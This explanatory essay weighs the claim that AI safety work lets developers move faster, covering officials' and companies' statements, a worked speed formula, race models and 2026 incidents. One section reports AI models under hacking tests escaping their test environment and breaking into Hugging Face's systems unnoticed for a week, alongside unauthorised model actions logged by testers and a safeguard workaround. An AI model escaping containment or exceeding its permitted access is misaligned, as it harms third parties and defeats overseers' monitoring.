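# The claim that safety work lets AI developers move faster, not slower

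## What the claim says and who has made it

AI companies devote some of their money and staff time to preventing harm from their own models. They test a model for dangerous abilities before release, train it to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers do with it, and occasionally hold it back. Some executives and officials have said, contrary to what most people assume, that this safety work lets developers move faster because it prevents accidents, calms the public, gives governments less reason to intervene, and makes customers more willing to buy.

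The rival view is that more safety means less speed. US Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, it could end up under Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in an order that the legal-affairs site Lawfare quotes, told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

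In this debate, safety work means research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and release decisions that aim to prevent harm from AI models. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The pace of progress is how fast model capabilities improve. Backlash is public, political or legal hostility that restricts AI development or use.

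"Faster" can refer to one developer or to the whole industry, and safety work can speed up the industry while slowing the developer that does it. Suppose a company spends six months testing a model and catches a fault that would have led to a disaster and then a national ban. The industry has gained time, perhaps years, but the company has lost six months to rivals who did no testing. Officials often use "faster" in a third sense, to mean how quickly businesses and government offices adopt existing models.

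### Three versions

The weak version is that safety work slows developers down less than it seems to, though it may still slow them down overall. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time lost in making a model behave as intended. On this view, a developer recovers part of that loss, for instance when safety research leads to a discovery that improves the model.

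According to the middle version, safety work saves more time than it takes over several years, because it prevents stoppages such as a ban, a forced withdrawal or a year in court. These stoppages have not happened, and the work saves time overall only if one was likely enough and long enough, and if the work made it less likely.

The strong version holds that the safest developer will also be the fastest. This compares individual companies, so it can be false even where the middle version is true of the industry, because a careless developer benefits from a calm public as much as a careful one does, without contributing to that calm. Speakers often switch between the three versions, frequently within one speech, and regularly cite evidence for the weak version in support of the strong one.

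### The brakes analogy

People who make this claim most often compare safety work to the brakes that let a car go fast. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the same image in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), where he wrote that motorcars travel faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes. He was writing about patents, trade secrets, long contracts and even price agreements among firms, not safety rules. These all look like pure restriction to anyone who studies an industry at a single moment. But he argued that investing while technology changes is like shooting at a moving target, and that firms will not commit money on a large scale without some protection. He concluded that such restrictions could produce more output in the long run than an uncontrolled rush full of catastrophes.

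That is close to the middle version, but Schumpeter added two warnings that people who borrow his image tend to leave out. He said the net effect depends on the circumstances and on how an industry restrains itself, and that a cartel covering everything might just as well sabotage all progress. He also conceded that nobody knows much about what would have happened without the restraints, a difficulty that applies fully to AI. Safety tests also differ from patents, which protect the investors who hold them. A safety test mostly protects users and bystanders, and it benefits the developer only if customers, courts or governments make sure it does.

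Recent writers who use the brake analogy are mostly discussing the adoption of AI. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Governance*, said that "the fastest cars need the best brakes", and complained that AI was being adopted faster than anyone could work out which brakes it needs. Ivey Business School's *In the AI race, the best brakes win* (2026) presents the same idea from Hubert Pun, a management professor, who compares internal governance to the brakes on a Formula 1 car. The failures that prompted the article include chatbots that made false promises and coding agents that wiped entire databases. The analogy works fairly well for companies adopting AI, since a firm that skips precautions can lose its own database. It fits frontier developers less well, because much of the damage from their failures may fall on people who never bought anything from them.

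The history of real cars offers a check on the claim. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Britain's in *The red flag (not that one)*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2026), because the investor Marc Andreessen had likened resistance to AI to the nineteenth-century laws that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of motor vehicles. Parliament had aimed those laws at steam traction engines, which frightened horses, and it dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built a petrol car. Speed limits of 14 and later 20 mph followed the full repeal of 1896, but drivers largely ignored them, and Parliament scrapped them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them on foot or on bicycles, when barely a tenth of households owned a car. A 30 mph limit for built-up areas arrived in 1935, this time enforced by unmarked police cars, and deaths fell by more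 than 10 per cent in the first year.

John Q tells the story as an argument for controls, but it is mixed evidence for the claim about speed. In the claim's favour, deaths led to a backlash within four years of the limits being removed, and restrictions plainly did not stop motoring from growing. British road deaths are now below 2,000 a year and deaths per kilometre have fallen by around 99 per cent, which together imply that the distance people travel by road has grown more than twentyfold. But the cars of 1934 had brakes, which did not save the pedestrians, and the backlash was only a mild rule about towns. An impatient carmaker looking back in 1936 could have concluded that going without limits had done the industry very little harm.

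### What officials said

In American politics the claim took shape in 2023. On 21 June, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for AI legislation at the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he said innovation had to be the "north star", but if people think AI innovation is unsafe and lacks guardrails, that will "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". This is the middle version of the claim, which is about the industry as a whole and depends on what the public believes about safety. Schumer also said companies may not put in guardrails on their own if their competitors don't have to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety makes the individual company faster.

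*A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, made the same political point to readers who dislike regulation. It argues that people are already worried, and that if nobody offers them a solution that lets development continue, they will adopt some other programme. AI could then face decades of stalled approvals, as nuclear power did. The essay also criticises some safety campaigns, recalling that in the 1820s, before any passenger line had opened, one commentator hoped Parliament would limit railways to eight or nine miles an hour.

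In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, delivered on 24 October 2024, President Biden's national security adviser said that early railway safety standards had let trains run faster through "increased certainty, confidence, and compatibility" (Sullivan, 2024). He argued that ensuring AI is secure and trustworthy would also speed the government up, a thesis he called a little counterintuitive. His reason was that officials who doubt a system's reliability are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. This is plausible, but it concerns how soon soldiers and analysts use AI and implies nothing about how soon developers release the next model.

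A month later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the claim concisely at the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. TIME quoted her as saying: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." The published text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, adds that safety also spares the industry "overly burdensome regulation". She had made a similar claim when the American institute published its strategy; MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils Vision for New AI Safety Institute* quotes her as saying that "safety fosters innovation". But other parts of the November speech suggest that safety can mean moving more slowly. Raimondo said that a system shouldn't be released if nobody can certify that it is safe, and that developers should build AI at a pace that lets society adjust.

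Both officials left office when Biden did. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a total reversal in the federal stance after that, with regulation now presented as the obstacle to innovation.

### What the companies said

Among frontier developers, the claim is most closely associated with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, made the commercial case in Perrigo's 2024 profile, *Inside Anthropic*, describing the company's central bet as proving in the market that "a safer technology makes more money". Clark's argument was only about money, but it comes close to the strong version of the claim if money buys computing power and computing power leads to progress.

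In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, warning that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" without preventing risks. It offered as a model its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of published rules that link the capabilities of its models to required safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that regulation would impose some burden, but said that safety requirements "could actually speed up progress if implemented carefully". It gave two reasons: its safety research had repeatedly had unexpected benefits for AI science in general, and the security measures in an RSP make a company's work harder to steal. Neither reason depends on public opinion. Both support the weak version of the claim, and the admission about burden suggests that Anthropic knew the limits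 of its argument.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expects customers to reward safety. WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* covers her appearance at the magazine's event in December 2025, where she responded to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Sacks had accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she told WIRED, and she argued that the world would get AI's benefits only if developers made the risks manageable. Her remark about customers is surely true, but it doesn't establish how much speed or capability they would give up for a safer product.

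Two months later her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast reported by Fortune (2026) that the company is under incredible commercial pressure and makes it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do". This counts a good deal against the strong version of the claim, because he heads the company with the most to gain from it.

Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. This is a claim about how safety practices spread, but people often mistake it for a claim about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

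OpenAI's essay on artificial general intelligence, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, recommends releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that people and institutions have time to adapt and no single release has to go right first time. This makes releasing products a safety measure, which nearly reverses the claim that safety work speeds up development. Google DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have argued in public that safety work brings speed. By the autumn of 2026, discussion inside the labs had moved towards pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) described a joint staff statement asking Washington to support the tools for pacing, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported similar calls. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping for voluntary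 slowdowns.

The press was still making the claim in September 2026, when The Straits Times published the columnist John Thornhill's *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026). The column presents the middle version of the claim. According to its subheading, any disaster could set off a furious backlash and an overreaction by regulators without stronger safeguards.

### The causal chain and where it can break

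Together, these statements describe a chain in which safety work leads to fewer accidents, and fewer accidents lead to less backlash and more public trust in the technology. Customers and investors then supply money and lawmakers leave developers free to build, which helps developers make better models sooner. Anthropic's point about research benefits is that safety work also leads to better models directly.

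Safety work may not prevent a serious accident, because tests can miss a fault and a company's tests don't cover other companies' models. If the public judges AI companies as a group, a careful company's reputation suffers when a careless one causes an accident.

Backlash also has causes other than accidents. Raimondo began her speech with workers who fear for their jobs, and a model can displace workers while working exactly as its maker intended. OpenAI concedes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that some of the disruption AI brings is "inseparable from progress", so testing cannot remove all of it.

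Trust depends on what people believe, and a developer can influence that without doing safety work. Safety-washing, which is presenting a product, company or piece of research as safer, or more about safety, than it is, may win the same trust with less effort. Honest safety work can also lose trust, because a company that publishes the dangers it finds gives the public new things to fear and gives critics like Sacks material for their criticism.

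Even real trust may bring in little money if buyers care more about price and capability. The freedom to build goes to every developer at once, including those who did nothing to earn it, so the argument may hold for the industry without supporting the strong version of the claim. A developer that gains both the money and the freedom still has to decide to use them to go faster. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

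## A simple calculation of when safety work saves time

Even if every link in that chain holds, safety work saves time only when it prevents more delay than it causes. A short calculation shows how much delay it must prevent to do so. The calculation covers one developer working alone, so "faster" here means that this developer's own models improve sooner. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real company.

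Suppose the developer spends a share s of its effort on safety and the rest on making its models more capable. When nothing interrupts its work, the developer progresses at 1 − s times its full speed. If s is 0.2, a year without interruptions yields 0.8 years of full-speed progress.

With no safety work, accidents happen L times per year of running, and each one stops work for D years. Safety work cuts the rate to L·e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the work is. Each extra unit of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining accidents, so the first unit prevents the most. Published race models use similar curves. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, the protection gained from a period τ of safety learning is 1 − e^(−λτ), which rises quickly and then flattens.

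A year of running therefore brings, on average, L·D·e^(−ks) years of stoppage. Dividing the progress made by the calendar time it takes gives the developer's long-run speed:

v(s) = (1 − s) / (1 + L·D·e^(−ks))

The part of the calculation that deals with stoppages is ordinary engineering. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives a machine's availability as the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair, which is the same quantity in different symbols. Engineers also have a broader measure that adds administrative delay to repair time. For an AI developer, D has to include both, because staff might fix a fault in a day while an investigation keeps the model off the market for months.

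### A worked example

With L = 0.5, D = 1 and k = 10, a developer that does no safety work has an accident every two running years and loses a year each time, so it makes two years of progress every three years. Each 7 per cent of its effort that it puts into safety work halves the accident rate.

| Share of effort on safety | Running years per accident | Calendar time stopped | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
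| 0% | 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 23% | 0.73 |
| 13.4% | 7.6 | 12% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 15 | 6% | 0.75 |
| 32% | 49 | 2% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 297 | 0.3% | 0.50 |

Speed peaks near 0.77, about 15 per cent above its starting value, when the developer spends between 13 and 14 per cent of its effort on safety. At 32 per cent, speed is back to its starting value.

Even with numbers chosen to suit it, the claim holds only up to a point. People who make it usually compare some safety work with none, and in this calculation any share below 32 per cent is faster than none. But companies normally debate whether to do more safety work than they already do, and a developer at 15 per cent would slow itself down by doing more.

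The fastest developer still has accidents, about one every eight years of running time. More safety work could prevent most of these, but it would take longer than the stoppages it avoided. That may be acceptable if an accident means a faulty release and some angry customers, but the amount of safety work that maximises speed is much too small if an accident means deaths.

### When the first unit of safety work pays

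The developer's first 1 per cent of safety effort costs it 1 per cent of its speed. In return, the expected stoppage per running year, L·D, falls by k per cent of itself. Calendar time per running year is 1 + L·D, so it shrinks by k·L·D/(1 + L·D) per cent. The first unit of safety work therefore raises speed only if

k·L·D / (1 + L·D) > 1

In the worked example, the left side is 5/1.5, or about 3.3, so the first 1 per cent of effort recovers about 3.3 per cent.

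L·D could instead be 0.05, with an accident every ten years that stops work for six months, or one every two years that stops it for about five weeks. With k still at 10, the left side drops to 0.5/1.05, or 0.48. The first 1 per cent of effort spent on safety then recovers less than half a per cent, and each further 1 per cent recovers less. This developer moves at 0.95 with no safety work. It would move at 0.85 if it spent 13.4 per cent of its effort on safety, as in the worked example.

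The claim therefore fails if accidents are rare, if stoppages are short, or if safety work doesn't prevent much. With k at 10, if a developer has an accident every two years of running time, each stoppage must last nearly three months before safety work saves any time. If it has one every ten years of running time, each stoppage must last more than thirteen months.

Of the three inputs, k is probably the hardest to estimate. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The accidents a safety team prevents are hard to count, unlike outages, which a company can count and time.

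The formula also treats safety effort as adding nothing to capability, which understates its benefit if safety research sometimes improves the product. If a fraction f of the effort also improves the product, the 1 on the right of the condition becomes 1 − f. A developer with L·D of 0.05 would then gain speed from its first safety work if slightly more than half of that work also advanced its models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) likewise finds that such spillovers change the burden of a fixed safety rule.

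### Harms outside the formula

If an accident hurts people but doesn't stop the developer, D is zero and work to prevent it only slows the developer down. A lot of harm from AI could be like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the harm falls on the victims. Customers can give developers some of the missing incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes firms that build on a provider's model, bear costs when it is unsafe, and so will pay more for a safer one.

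The formula does not work for a disaster with no recovery. As D grows without limit, long-run speed falls to zero at every level of safety that leaves some risk, so the formula gives the same result for a reckless developer and a very careful one.

That case needs different reasoning, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides. It models a race between two firms in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' income. Roughly, a firm keeps advancing while the proportional gain in its profits is greater than the rate at which disaster threatens. Once the threat is greater, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. The race ends at a definite point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens. The firms protect themselves by giving up further progress, and nothing they do for safety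 makes them faster.

### Why a short race weakens the case

Long-run speed is an average over many accidents, but a race may end before the first one. Safety work slows development from the first day and saves time only once an accident would otherwise have happened.

Suppose two developers start on the same day with the inputs from the worked example. One does no safety work, and the other spends 13.4 per cent of its effort on it. After six months, the developer without safety work has made, on average, 5.3 months' worth of full-speed progress, and the other has made 5.0. Their average progress is equal at about ten months. After a year, the developer that does safety work is ahead on average, by 9.7 months to 9.4.

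The odds of being ahead shift more slowly than the averages. The careless developer leads about four times in five at six months, and still leads about two times in three after a year. Its average is lower because it occasionally has an early accident and loses most of the year. A company that expects the leader to take most of the market could therefore decide to skip the safety work, even knowing that it would be slower over a decade.

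In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence on race length when they simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is more successful. In short races, the prize for finishing first outweighs anything earned along the way, and developers who ignore safety take over unless the risk of a setback is high. In long races, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, and safe developers mostly prevail.

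The short-race model has two thresholds for the chance of a setback, which wipes out everything a developer has won. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the group as a whole does better with safety once that chance exceeds 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only above 78 per cent. Between those figures, carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain if all were careful. The first threshold is 1 minus 1 over the speed ratio. If a developer gains its speed by dropping safety work that takes a share s of its effort, this threshold equals s. So if safety takes 13.4 per cent of effort, the group gains from it once the setback risk passes 13.4 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only above about 71 per cent.

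*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what the opponent had just done. They were not running AI companies, so the result is better evidence of how people react to falling behind than of how a company's board would.

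Another generous assumption in the formula is that safety work starts to protect the developer at once, when research takes time to produce anything useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In one policy Gan examines, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

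At the lowest safety productivity for which this works, a version of the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the lab's services over five years, but they lose all of it over the first two, so anyone judging the policy after two years would see almost none of its benefits. The more capable models also arrive later than they would have at full speed, so the lab gains a better chance of survival but saves no time.

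A short period can also make delay less useful. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an extra month lets safety knowledge build up but also leaves a dangerous model in use for a month longer. Gan compares an 18-month period with a nine-month one that carries the same total risk. In both, the knowledge gained from a month's delay cuts cumulative hazard by roughly 11 percentage points. But the extra exposure adds back 2.6 points in the longer period and 6.4 in the shorter one, where it cancels more than half of the benefit.

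### What the published race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

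When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much each would hate to see another win, and μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If e and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent instead of 50.

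These results can't test the claim that safety work saves time, though they seem to count against it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score at the outset, and accidents never delay a team because a disaster can happen only after somebody has won. They work out what follows if safety always slows a team down. Han and colleagues come closer to the one-developer calculation, since their unsafe developers can lose everything to a setback, but they also set in advance how much faster unsafe developers move.

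*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is more compatible with the claim. In its model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and a parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The one-developer formula has no such parameter, which is a serious omission if more capable models are harder to control. The alignment tax is large when θ is high, and shrinks or disappears when θ is low or negative. The paper suggests θ could be low or negative where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

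θ also decides what cheaper computing power does. If safety and performance respond equally to extra computing, cheaper computing makes identical competitors safer when θ is below 1 and less safe when it is above 1. In the second case performance outruns the work needed to keep it safe. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. In that result a lead pays for safety, which is the reverse of safety producing a lead.

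*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a more favourable case, in which one company builds a general model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. Weak safety rules that bind only the second company can backfire, but rules that bind both can raise safety and performance together. However, this improves the quality of the product, not how soon it arrives.

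### Risk compensation

All this assumes that a developer keeps its extra protection, but it may offset that protection by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study which found that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing.

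The essay models a single AI lab with no competitors. The lab values capability and wants to survive, and outside researchers supply the safety work. In the simplest case, doubling the safety work leads the lab to double its capability, and the chance of catastrophe does not change. If people at the lab think life without AI is better than dying in an AI catastrophe, the result is worse, because safety work can lead a lab that would have built nothing to build something risky. The essay compares this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes.

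Aviation also shows the limit of the argument. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers would have gained very little from more reckless flying. The essay's extreme results depend on the value of capability to the lab rising without a ceiling.

Competition can have a similar effect. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. In the model, a breakthrough that makes safety cheaper leads companies to build riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. It can even raise total risk, though Modeling Cooperation calls that highly unlikely in practice. The breakthrough helps most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance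 as far as they practically can and can't respond by pushing it further. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a related result for rival states. If they are holding back from the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will lead them to take more risks, which will weaken or reverse the benefit.

The one-developer formula produces a mild version of this effect. If k doubles to 20, making safety work twice as effective, the safety share that maximises speed falls from 13.4 to 10.7 per cent. Accidents drop from one every eight running years to one every seventeen, but they would drop to one every twenty-nine if the developer kept its safety share at 13.4 per cent. The developer gives up about a quarter of the possible reduction in accidents in exchange for more speed.

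In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan gets figures of similar size for a race between three labs. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. Gan also models a rule that forces every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power. The labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, and the race finishes in just under 16 months instead of 18, according to the paper's formula for arrival dates.

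Here safety work does make the whole industry faster, but hardly in the way its advocates mean. The labs speed up because racing has become less dangerous, not because they avoid stoppages or win trust. Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario, and safety work doesn't speed firms up in every model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models a race in which research creates a shared risk of disaster. Firms in that model race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, but faster progress in safety makes them more likely to hold back.

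## Avoiding backlash and government intervention

Safety work saves a developer more time when the stoppages it prevents are long. In the scenario that people who make the claim usually have in mind, an accident, or the discovery that a model can do something alarming, frightens or angers the public, and the government responds by imposing a long stoppage. A general ban would slow the whole industry, while an order against one company's model would slow that company and may even help its rivals.

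### What safety work changes at each step

Careful developers should have fewer accidents, but they also run tests that reveal alarming capabilities a careless developer would miss. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after early tests of its forthcoming model Astra, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Nobody can know whether the safety work that caused this delay saved time overall, because that depends on whether releasing Astra without the tests would have led to a longer stoppage.

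Public anger seems to depend more on how dangerous people think AI is than on what they think of the companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also found that trust in AI companies had no significant effect on support for stronger regulation once the analysis included perceived risk. A good reputation may therefore protect a company only if it makes people less afraid of AI.

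Schumer warned that people who see no guardrails might halt AI altogether, and one poll gives the warning some support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. When the only choices were a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63 per cent preferred the ban and 17 per cent preferred no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was a set of safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban.

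But those standards were compulsory. The same voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Voluntary action by companies is not what most voters say they want, but it could still help indirectly, because a developer that already runs good tests needs little extra work to comply with a testing law.

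A government hearing takes up executives' time and a product withdrawal interrupts sales, but only a limit on training or computing power directly slows the next model. Safety work may shorten such a limit, because a developer with good tests and records can find the fault sooner and show officials that it has fixed the problem.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Measuring dangerous abilities is safety work, so the accident happened during work meant to prevent accidents.

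OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it found evidence that its own models had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the day after. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

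OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

According to the same statement, the company responded to the incident by immediately pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared them to resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety before. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone had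 probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The accident did not cause all of this delay. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the Astra findings would have slowed some of the same work anyway.

Politicians responded mostly by requesting information. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, complaining that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The Office of Rep. Casar sent a letter asking the company to publish its logs. Neither letter could stop a training run. OpenAI imposed the pause itself, perhaps partly to forestall something worse, but also because it needed to repair its test environment. It lost time even though neither the public nor the government had forced it to pause.

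OpenAI's earlier safety work did not prevent the accident or the stoppage. It is harder to say whether more safety work would have made the company faster. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so ten weeks of monitoring take two weeks' worth of computing. If the monitoring prevented nothing worse than two-week pauses, it would have to prevent about five a year to make up for the computing it uses.

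The true requirement is probably lower, because some of the work stopped for longer than two weeks. The next accident could also be much worse. Forlini mentions an attack on a bank or a hospital, which would surely have drawn a stronger response than letters. Still, the one serious accident on record delayed the developer by a few weeks, whereas people who make this argument usually warn of a national ban.

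A source told Axios that the incident started a broader change in how the labs think about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that were right, Anthropic would have gained time on a rival through better safety work, as the strong version of the claim predicts.

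The evidence for this is poor. Anthropic had reported similar escapes during its internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He also argued that the whole industry should slow down, and did not propose that Anthropic use any advantage it had gained to go faster.

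### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government intervened against a developer that had caused no known accident. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was released for general use. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

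Anthropic had done most of what the claim recommends. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to break them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

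The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the workaround exposed none of those abilities and that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would stop.

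Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Safety work did not prevent this stoppage, and outside testing helped cause it. If Amazon had not discovered the weakness in Anthropic's models, nobody would have issued the order, and the models would have stayed on the market at least until someone with worse intentions found the same weakness.

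Safety work may have shortened the stoppage. Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. A company without an experienced safeguards team would probably have needed longer. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

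Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. If those promises ended the dispute, cooperation mattered more than the quality of the safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The old ones had not kept the department from acting, which counts against the claim.

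Besides its order restricting Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Older models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. Officials seem to have reacted to how capable the new models were, rather than to carelessness by their developers. If so, a developer attracts intervention by moving ahead, however careful it is.

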